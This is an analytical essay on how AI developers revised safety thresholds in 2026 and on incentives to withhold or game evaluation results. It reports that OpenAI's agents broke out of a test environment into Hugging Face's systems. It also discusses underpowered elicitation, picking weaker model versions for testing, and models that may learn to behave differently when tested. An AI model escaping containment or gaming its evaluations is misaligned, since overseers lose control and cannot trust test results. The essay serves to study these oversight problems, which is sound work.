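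### The pause pledge

Version 2.2 described the whole policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place, it would first look for interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was sufficient. Anthropic expected to go this far only rarely.

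Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it now only recommends the stronger security that could protect model weights from theft by states.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model that could greatly speed up research. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Neither promise applies when several companies are at a similar stage and one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation.

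The stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

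Whether this broke a commitment depends partly on the old escape clause. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In 2024, it broadened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the United States government to regulate.

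Williams and Freund conclude that the broader clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But Anthropic removed the pledge by amendment instead of using the clause, and wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A promise with exceptions is still binding when none of them applies, so Anthropic withdrew a real commitment, though a weak one. The pledge had some force, since a company that broke it could expect public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Williams and Freund report that some people trusted Anthropic less after the change.

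No published result had forced Anthropic to pause by February 2026. It did have a much better idea of what the pledge would cost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and said that the highest security levels were not yet possible, according to Williams and Freund. (He also argued that the old policy put pressure on the company's risk assessments.)

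Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 what it would lose by pausing alone, and its original emergency clause shows that it had thought about reckless competitors. It still chose a much narrower exception than this one. But Karnofsky thinks that sufficient regulation now looks unlikely. If Anthropic made its pledge expecting governments to soon hold its competitors to similar rules, it has since learned that it was wrong. The company probably withdrew the pledge partly because of this new information and partly to avoid a loss it could have foreseen. Of all the revisions since 2023, this one comes closest to the flood plain example, because Anthropic made the promise when it was easy to keep and gave it up as keeping it was about to become hard.

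### The AI research threshold

Version 3.0 also changed the threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic has revised this threshold more often than any other.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic promised to do on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower level | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a documented case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
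| 2.2, upper level | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states |
| 3.0 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, detailed logging of AI development, alignment assessments and reviewed risk reports |
| 3.4 | Replacing all research staff at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress through automation | The same as in 3.0 |

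The removal of the lower level deserves the closest look because Anthropic had already reported a relevant result. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling the level out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with one threshold close to the old upper level. This change loosened the threshold and applied to models that Anthropic had already tested.

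Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic judged that it could still rule the level out, so the rule did not yet apply. But it had foreseen in 2025 that the evidence might become unclear, and had chosen to be cautious if it did. When the evidence did become unclear, Anthropic removed the threshold. Of the revisions on record, this one departs most clearly from what the reviser would have written in advance.

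The practical loss was smaller than it sounds because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security in place. It had also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, which covered part of the documented case that the lower level would have required. Version 3.0 then introduced regular risk reports for all deployed models, but Anthropic gave up the duty to show that it had reduced these risks to an acceptable level.

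The one remaining threshold proved difficult to define. The old upper level used a numerical estimate. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added a factor of 3, for a total of about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such progress in one year would be 35², or 1,225-fold growth, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

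In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. A company could double its researchers' output without doubling its progress, because progress also depends on computing power and other inputs. The clarification therefore raised the threshold for anyone who had thought "doubling" meant productivity. Anthropic said on its website that the edit left the substance largely unchanged, but in its changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to better reflect its intent.

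Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, went further. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect and the fastest it has observed over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI. If the fastest such pace were 50-fold a year, the new threshold would be 50², or 2,500-fold, so a year of 1,500-fold progress would meet the version 3.0 threshold but not the new one.

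Anthropic also said it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools kept progress steady when a shortage of computing power would otherwise have halved its pace. The pace would then be double what it would have been without AI, but Anthropic said steady progress gives no reason to expect a runaway acceleration. It explained that the threshold was always meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

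The new text is looser than version 3.0 on both points. But the explanation is consistent with learning, since people often discover what they meant by a rule only when they try to apply it to an awkward case. Later events also count against the idea that the revision let Anthropic avoid the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article co-credited to a bot, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this finding on what it expected from future models, and did not believe its newest released model had met the threshold by itself.

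METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, one week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the result was so close to the threshold, a small change in the definition could have determined whether Anthropic had crossed it.

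The larger loosening was in what Anthropic must do after such a finding. The November finding would probably have met the old upper level, since the fastest pace in a period can't be slower than the average. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would then have needed security strong enough to keep out state-backed thieves. Without that security, it would have had to restrict deployment and further training unless its escape clause applied. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has a list of security and monitoring projects to complete, but it must delay development only in the two situations that depend on its competitors.

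On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is shorter than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Amodei said was not prompted by a safety incident. No threshold required either step, so Anthropic can reverse both without amending a threshold.

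### The missing cyber category

Anthropic never had a formal cyber threshold. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations among abilities that needed further investigation, and Anthropic left decisions about a threshold and safeguards to a future version. So Anthropic did not remove a threshold when version 3.0 dropped the mention of cyber operations, although it reported the cyber results of Claude Mythos Preview only weeks later.

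Anthropic had still committed to consulting experts, testing its models' cyber abilities before or after release, and documenting any important results. If version 2.2 had still been in force, the company would have had to test and report on Mythos Preview, but the policy would not have required any particular safeguard, whatever the results.

Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removal. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe on the scale the policy covers. If so, the removal reflected learning, or at least a change of mind. The dates don't show whether anyone at Anthropic had seen strong cyber results from Mythos Preview before 24 February.

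The same revision removed radiological and nuclear weapons, which has attracted less notice. Unlike cyber operations, these weapons fell under a formal threshold with required safeguards. Under version 2.2, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education build such a weapon would have needed ASL-3 protections. Version 3.0 requires those protections only for chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This plainly loosened the requirement, and Williams and Freund found no stated reason for it either.

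### The novel weapons threshold

On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Two weeks later, in the system card reporting Claude Mythos 5's test results, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold.

In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make and use a weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Version 3.3 changed the wording, and version 3.4 keeps the change. The model must now be able to stand in for the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team with recent doctoral graduates that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to that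 of COVID-19.

One change loosens the rule, because a model must now be able to replace a leading expert to reach the threshold, whereas significant help used to be enough. But the threshold now also covers weapons that are less destructive, which makes the rule stricter.

| Hypothetical model | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an expert team significant help with a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but can't replace a leading specialist | Reached | Not reached |
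| Replaces a leading specialist in designing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not reached | Reached |

Anthropic said it made the revision because the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". How much the revision mattered for Mythos 5 depends on whether that model resembled the case in the first row. Anthropic probably had at least early test results by 26 May, since such tests take time. Its rules for amendments require board approval and publication by the date the change takes effect, but they don't exempt a model already under test, so the new wording applied to Mythos 5.

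None of this shows that Anthropic changed the wording because of what it had found. It never promised to keep the wording, and a threshold based on a specific shortage of experts may well be easier to assess than one based on "significant" help. The revision also changed Anthropic's duties less than it would have under version 2.2, when the company expected a comparable threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers.

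To rule out that the threshold was tailored to the results, a reader would need to see Mythos 5 judged against both the old and new wordings. Anthropic could publish such a comparison whenever it revises a threshold during testing, and doing so would take little work.

Other changes in 2026 affected who could check Anthropic's work. Version 3.2 tightened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on its policy, request outside reviews of risk reports. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it removes material from a public risk report. But it only requires the company to show the full report to at least 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance could previously read it. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth as reasons for this change.

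### Tightening at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI moved in the other direction in August 2026. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the following month, after warning that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

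OpenAI knew the results when it tightened its requirements, and it applied the new ones to Astra as well as to later models, but it had never promised to keep its safeguards at their old level. Its framework had not specified the safeguards for Critical models, so OpenAI had to do so once a model came close to that threshold. It would very likely have written stricter containment rules earlier if it had foreseen the breach. The tightening therefore looks like a response to what OpenAI had learned and, to some extent, to public pressure.

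OpenAI judged Astra against the capability threshold in its existing framework, while the rewrite was still under way. Anthropic, by contrast, judged Mythos 5 after version 3.3 had taken effect.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes what the company has added since July. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. Models need a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also requires safety cases and stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its standards. These changes all affect safeguards and procedures. The framework's clause on less careful competitors would loosen safeguards, but using it on its stated terms would not break a commitment.

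Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision also mainly tightened its framework. It raised the recommended security levels but did not tighten the cyber threshold, so a model that fell short of that threshold in March would still fall short in May. Because Google DeepMind only recommends these security levels, raising them neither kept nor broke a firm promise. Google DeepMind also allows itself to adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, which matters more for credibility. Because its rules permit this, an adjustment wouldn't break a commitment, but outsiders also can't rely very much on the alert threshold.

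### When only the measurement changes

In March 2026, METR corrected its estimates of AI models' time horizons, lowering those for recent models by up to 20%. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task.

A correction like this can change a developer's obligations without changing the threshold. Suppose a framework required stronger safeguards for models with a time horizon of 300 minutes or more. If METR had measured a model at 350 minutes, the safeguards would have applied. After a 20% downward correction, the model's time horizon would be 280 minutes, and they would no longer apply.

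METR already knew the results when it made the correction, which applied to models it had already measured. Both facts would be grounds for suspicion in a threshold revision, but they are unavoidable here because the error was in the old values. Nobody would promise in advance to keep using a figure after finding an error in it. However, a developer could present a convenient change to its own test as a correction, and outsiders would have difficulty telling the difference. METR's correction is easier to trust because METR does not build the models and gains nothing from a lower score.

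### The revisions compared

In each of the threshold and safeguard revisions above, a developer changed its own rules. None of them involved an outside evaluator or regulator tightening a threshold after a developer had reported its results, as in the two-round example. METR's review of Anthropic's August report is the closest case because METR interpreted the company's figures more severely than the company did, but METR could not change the threshold or its consequences. The record since 2023 is therefore better evidence about developers' temptation to loosen their own thresholds than about evaluators' temptation to tighten them.

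| Author and date | Change | Direction | Timing | Did it break a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Replication threshold became a checkpoint | Looser | After autonomy tests, but before any model had reached a harmful threshold, according to Anthropic | Yes, a provisional one; probably learning |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests early | Looser | Less than two months before the ASL-3 announcement | Yes, openly |
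| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed protection against theft by insiders | Looser | Days before the ASL-3 announcement | Yes, before it had applied to any model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge | Looser | Before any published result had required a pause | Yes, a weak one; closest to time inconsistency |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed the lower AI research level | Looser | Two weeks after reporting that it was hard to rule out | Yes, though other reports did part of the same work |
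| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed cyber operations | Looser | Weeks before Mythos Preview's cyber results | Only a promise to test and report |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Raised recommended security | Stricter | No clear link to a particular result | No |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Reworded the novel weapons threshold | Mixed | Two weeks before the Mythos 5 system card | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold | Looser | Four months before Anthropic announced that it had met it | Probably not; the stated intent stayed the same |
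| OpenAI, from August 2026 | Strengthened security and monitoring | Stricter | After the Hugging Face breach and early findings on Astra | No |
| METR, March 2026 | Corrected time-horizon estimates | Neither; the measurement changed | After publishing the original values | No |

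## Whether developers report less when they expect tighter thresholds

None of the revisions since 2023 involved an outside standard-setter tightening a threshold after seeing a developer's results, but developers may still withhold results in case one does. How much they gain from this depends on how others interpret their silence. If everyone assumes that a silent developer has something to hide, even developers with mediocre results are better off reporting them. Economists call this *unravelling*.

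### Why silence can look like bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined someone selling boxes of apples. Customers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller can't lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says a box contains at least six apples, customers conclude it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

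A seller with competitors has an obvious reason to disclose quality, since he wants customers to tell his products from worse ones. Grossman found, more surprisingly, that a monopolist has to disclose it too.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can correct any opinion that is too low by showing all the data, so buyers never undervalue the product. Buyers who understand his motives are also right on average, which means they can't overvalue it either, and he gains nothing by hiding data.

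Unravelling in AI requires that outsiders can check a result, that reporting it puts no burden on the developer, and that everyone knows the developer has it. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a test that outsiders can rerun is like the diamond's weight, while a general assurance that a model is safe is more like the doctor's claim.

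Grossman also assumed that the seller and the buyer would never deal with each other again, to give the seller the strongest possible reason to mislead. This meant that the apple seller couldn't suffer later for having revealed a full box. With AI thresholds, a continuing relationship can make honesty harder, because a developer will face the same standard-setter with its next model and could suffer then for what it reports now.

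### An example with five scores

Suppose a developer's score on a safety test is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The developer can report its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Evaluators assume that a silent developer has the average score of all silent developers. The developer's payoff equals the evaluators' estimate of its score.

If reporting is free and everyone starts out silent, evaluators estimate each developer's score at 60. Developers with 80 or 100 do better by reporting. The average among the rest is then 40, so developers with 60 report too. That lowers the average to 30, so developers with 40 also report. Only developers with 20 stay silent, so evaluators can infer their score.

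Now suppose a developer that reports expects to lose 25 points because the standard may be tightened. This would be the expected loss if, for example, reporting made tightening 50 percentage points more likely and the developer would lose 50 points under the tighter standard. If everyone is silent, each developer gets the average, which is 60. A developer with 100 would get 75 by reporting, so it reports. A developer with 80 would get only 55, so at first it stays silent. But once the developers with 100 have reported, the average among the silent falls to 50, and those with 80 report too. The average is now 40. A developer with 60 would get 35 by reporting, so it stays silent and the unravelling stops.

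However, if evaluators had expected developers with a score of 60 to report from the start, they would have estimated a silent developer's score at 30. A developer with 60 would then have been better off reporting, since 35 is more than 30. With the same cost, that developer may therefore report or stay silent, depending on what evaluators expect.

The top scorer may have more to lose than the others, because the evaluator can see from its result how far the standard could rise. In the two-round example, the evaluator demanded more only from a developer that had shown it could do more. Suppose reporting takes 45 points from a developer with 100 and 25 from any other developer. If everyone is silent, developers with 80 and 100 would each get 55 by reporting, which is less than the 60 they get by staying silent, so nobody reports.

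| Cost of reporting | Who reports | Evaluators' estimate for a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Developers with 40, 60, 80 or 100 | 20 |
| 25 for everyone, starting from silence | Developers with 80 or 100 | 40 |
| 25 for everyone, if evaluators expect a 60 to report | Developers with 60, 80 or 100 | 30 |
| 45 for a score of 100, 25 for the others | Possibly nobody | 60 |

With the costs in the last row, another possible outcome is that the high scorers report, because silence is worth less to them once evaluators expect a report. But every developer prefers that nobody reports, in which case each gets 60. If the developers scoring 80 and 100 report, they get 55 each and the rest get 40. Developers as a group therefore have no reason to start reporting, although evaluators then can't tell the safest developer from the least safe.

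### When a developer might have no result

Silence is less suspicious if the developer might have nothing to report. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one and slightly overrate a bad product.

Suppose half of the developers in the five-score example have no usable result, and reporting is free. Developers with 20 or 40 now stay silent, because evaluators can't distinguish them from developers with no usable result. Of every seven silent developers, five have no usable result and an average score of 60, one has 20 and one has 40. Evaluators therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 51, so a developer with 60 still reports.

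Developers who only want to hide poor results will still report good ones, but those who fear tighter thresholds may withhold good results too. Outsiders can use this difference to tell the two causes apart.

Milgrom's proof requires that buyers can verify even a seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He left the case where buyers can't verify it to later work.

### Ways to withhold a result

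A developer can avoid having a result to report by not running the test. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They have no data on how often this happens.

Developers can also test late, so that the results arrive after a release or a regulator's review. Delays often have innocent explanations. Holden Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal account of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, that the results of a large randomised trial were still forthcoming more than nine months after Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was holding them back, but an outsider would have had trouble telling whether the study was slow or the results were being withheld.

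A summary lets a developer choose which results people see. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to look at only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows his best data, and the buyer assumes that the rest is no better than the worst item shown. This assumption protects the buyer only if he knows that there is more data. Suppose test scores are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 100. A single score will average 50, but the best of four will average 80 and the best of nine will average 90, so someone who reads about one high score needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

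Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, list four options for what the public is told about outside evaluators' findings: nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected its conclusions.

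A developer can publish every score and still not declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Whether the model has crossed it is a judgment, so outsiders can't check it as they would a score. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can't make a good case that the risk is low or a convincing case that it is high. According to him, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low enough, and nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in this position could report that its model hasn't crossed the threshold without lying, and might be too cautious if it reported otherwise.

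### What compulsory reporting fixes

In Grossman's example, a law against lying is enough because the seller volunteers all the information. A duty to report becomes useful when unravelling stops early. In the five-score example, it would immediately end a situation in which no developer reports. It would also reveal the scores of 20 and 40, which developers would not report voluntarily if reporting lost them 25 points.

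A duty to report prevents a developer from hiding a good result, but the developer still loses points for achieving one. With the larger deduction for the top scorer, a developer that reports 100 ends up with 100 − 45 = 55 points, and one that reports 80 ends up with 80 − 25 = 55. If the developer can choose how much safety work to do, it gains nothing by improving from 80 to 100, and won't do so if the improvement requires any money or effort.

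The duty also leaves the developer free to decide when to test and how much effort to put into elicitation, unless the law covers these too. Some rules now require outside scrutiny. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

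Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface, without access to the developer's internal systems. They can produce their own results this way, but they cannot find out which results the developer has left out. Charnock and colleagues therefore favour *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. It uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

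An evaluator with this kind of access could partly verify that a developer has reported everything it knows. How much it can verify depends on what the company lets it see. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

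### Experiments on the ratchet effect

The ratchet effect is easier to study in a laboratory than in an AI company, because the experimenter knows how productive each participant is. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran a game between firms and planners in China, with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in their jobs. In theory, productive firms should imitate unproductive ones.

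Participants moved towards this outcome only gradually and never fully reached it. Raising the money at stake fivefold made them significantly more strategic at the start. Describing the players as planners and managers made the real managers more strategic but had little effect on the students.

AI developers have experience and a lot at stake, so they would probably notice the danger of a tighter threshold sooner than most of these participants. But some productive firms kept revealing that they were productive even after practice, and the calculations in the five-score example don't account for this, so a loss of 25 points might stop fewer developers from reporting than those calculations suggest.

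Charness, Kuhn and Villeval also found in experiments that labour market competition nearly eliminated the ratchet effect. Without competition, participants held back substantially. Competition reduced this whether the market favoured employers or workers. AI developers compete hard for customers, but they can't easily take a good safety result to a rival regulator that promises to treat them better. The findings therefore apply better to developers that can win business with their results than to those that mainly want to avoid a stricter rule.

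Participants in both studies chose how much to produce, not whether to publish a test result. The experiments therefore show that people respond to the fear of higher demands, but not how often a developer would respond by withholding results.

### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky gives the most direct testimony from inside a developer. People generally understood Anthropic's old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once a model reached the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

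He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls as a result.

Karnofsky was well placed to see this, and it is awkward for an employee to admit. But he had been pushing to change the policy for about a year, and the pressure he describes is one of his reasons for changing it. He is also judging decisions that he and his colleagues were involved in. Reasonable people can lean the same way on a series of close calls even if each call looks reasonable.

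The pressure came from consequences that Anthropic had already written into its own policy, not from a fear that someone would tighten the threshold later. A policy that nobody could amend would probably have produced at least as much pressure. Karnofsky's testimony therefore supports the general point that people are reluctant to reach conclusions that would burden them, but it is only indirect evidence about thresholds that change.

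He thinks it will be easier to write honest risk reports now that a finding no longer triggers consequences he considers excessive. In the five-score example, this amounts to reducing the penalty for reporting. But the consequences of crossing a threshold include the safeguards or delay the threshold is meant to produce. Without them, evaluators may get a more honest report but have less power to act on it.

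Anthropic's later conduct fits his view. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause pledge, the company declared that it had met its AI research threshold. But its models had also improved in the meantime, and it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, under the old policy. OpenAI also declared that Astra had reached Critical, which brought heavy restrictions, though a denial might have persuaded few people after the Hugging Face attack. Developers do sometimes announce findings that bring them new burdens, perhaps most readily when outsiders already suspect them.

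Karnofsky also reports that publishing can improve conduct. Anthropic had written a public report on its ASL-3 safeguards, and when employees later considered weakening one, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### How much developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some questions and added companies, so the fall does not mean that every developer became more secretive.

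Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Capability thresholds don't depend on training data or usage figures, so fear of tighter thresholds is unlikely to explain the secrecy about them. A desire to protect trade secrets is a better explanation. The reason is less clear for computing power, because some laws use it to decide which models they cover.

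An overall transparency score also can't show whether a developer has left out a safety result. A company could answer every question about its testing methods and still omit its most worrying result.

### Fear of tightening and other reasons for silence

Kolt and colleagues identify four things that might discourage developers from reporting. Competitors could exploit a developer's commercial secrets, bad news could harm its reputation, disclosures could expose it to lawsuits, and rivals might not report in return. Charnock and colleagues raise similar worries about secrets, reputation and the law, and add that assessments take time and staff away from other work.

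Neither list includes the fear of a tighter threshold. Its absence from Kolt and colleagues' list is surprising because they want policymakers to use the reports to write standards that keep up with AI, and a developer that reports a good result could then face a tighter threshold because of it. Three of the ten researchers worked on the paper while at Google DeepMind, so the omission may mean that this fear is not prominent inside companies. It may also mean that regulators had not yet given companies a reason for it.

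| Reason for silence | What is most likely to go missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a tighter threshold | Unusually good safety results, and dangerous abilities just below a cut-off | A believable promise about how the standard-setter will use the result |
| Secrecy | Training methods, data and details that could help attackers | Confidential reports to a government body |
| Liability and reputation | Accidents and known faults | Legal protection or anonymity |
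| Haste | Anything slow to test, whether good or bad | More time and staff before release |

A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving commercially sensitive information only to the government, which would reassure a developer that worries about competitors. But a developer that worries about tighter thresholds would be especially reluctant to tell the government, which could tighten them. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing developers' names from some reports, though trusted government bodies would still see the names. Anonymity could protect a developer's reputation, but a standard-setter can still learn from an unnamed result what developers can achieve.

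Several leading companies have promised the British government early access to their models for safety research, which suggests that they worry more about publicity and competitors than about what officials might learn. But the UK AI Security Institute, which does the testing, can't tighten a threshold, and companies might share less with a regulator that could.

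## How developers can shape results to meet a moving threshold

A duty to report every result doesn't help much if developers can influence the results. Developers choose how to run their tests and can train a model with a particular test in mind. Researchers call either practice *gaming* when it changes the score without changing what the score is supposed to measure.

### Four forms of gaming

A fixed threshold gives a developer a target to aim at. If the developer expects the threshold to tighten after good results, it has a reason to hide how much it could still improve, which is known as the ratchet effect. Whether a fixed threshold or an expected tightening does more harm depends on how the developer games the test.

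A developer can get a lower score on a test of dangerous ability by putting little effort into elicitation. If the cut-off is 50 and a thorough test would produce a score of 40, a developer that is sure the cut-off will stay at 50 gains nothing from a weaker test. But if it thinks a 40 might prompt the standard-setter to lower the cut-off to 35, it has a reason to test less thoroughly and report a 30. The expectation of a stricter cut-off therefore makes weak elicitation a bigger problem, because it tempts even developers whose models are well below the current cut-off. A weak test can also be the innocent result of a tight schedule.

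Training towards the test is a bigger problem when the test is fixed, because developers have time to study it. Sometimes this happens by accident. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco point out in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard tests had ended up in the training data. A developer can also train on the same kind of task without seeing the questions. Raising the pass mark doesn't prevent this if the questions stay the same, since the developer can respond with more of the same training.

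A developer can also stop work once the score is just on the right side of a threshold. It may stop improving a model at 61 if the pass mark on a safety test is 60, or stop training at 49 if the cut-off for a dangerous ability is 50. This is easier when the threshold is fixed, because a developer that expects it to tighten has to guess where to stop. Stopping at 49 serves the threshold's purpose if the model really is less capable as a result, but it is gaming if the developer holds down the tested ability while similar, untested abilities keep growing.

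The fourth method is to choose which version of a model to test. Suppose five versions score 44, 47, 49, 52 and 56 on a test of dangerous ability, and the cut-off is 50. If the cut-off is fixed, the developer can pass by testing any of the first three. If the developer expects the cut-off to be lowered, it would rather test the version that scores 44, and may hurry to do so before the rule changes. Expecting a lower cut-off therefore probably makes the problem worse, though in both cases the developer has a reason not to test the version that scores 56. Requiring developers to test the strongest version in use would remove much of this choice.

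Gasser and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. The carmaker's software detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them, so the results did not reflect how it ran on the road. They warn that AI models can learn to do something similar without anyone telling them to.

Of the four methods, training towards the test is probably the best documented in AI. It is easier to show that developers have a reason to use the other three than to find out how often they do.

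### Why it can pay to react less to a score

Some developers are better at gaming evaluations than others, or care more about the result, so they inflate their scores by different amounts. An evaluator therefore can't correct for gaming by subtracting 10 points from every score. A score of 80 might come from a very safe model or from a developer that is very good at gaming.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how strongly a decision-maker should react to such a score. Applied to AI, their model gives a developer's score as

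*x* = *η* + *mβγ*,

where *η* is the score it would get without gaming, *γ* is its gaming ability and *m* is how easy the test is to game. The evaluator estimates *η* by multiplying the score by a weight *β* and adding a constant. The greater the weight, the more a developer gains by gaming, and the less the score reveals about *η*.

Suppose *m* is 1, and *η* and *γ* are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. The evaluator's average squared error is then (1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴. The first term is the error from reacting too little to real differences between developers, and the second is the error from gaming.

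| What the evaluator does | Weight on the score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1.00 |
| Overlooks gaming | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest scores | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Promises a lower weight and keeps the promise | 0.59 | 0.29 |
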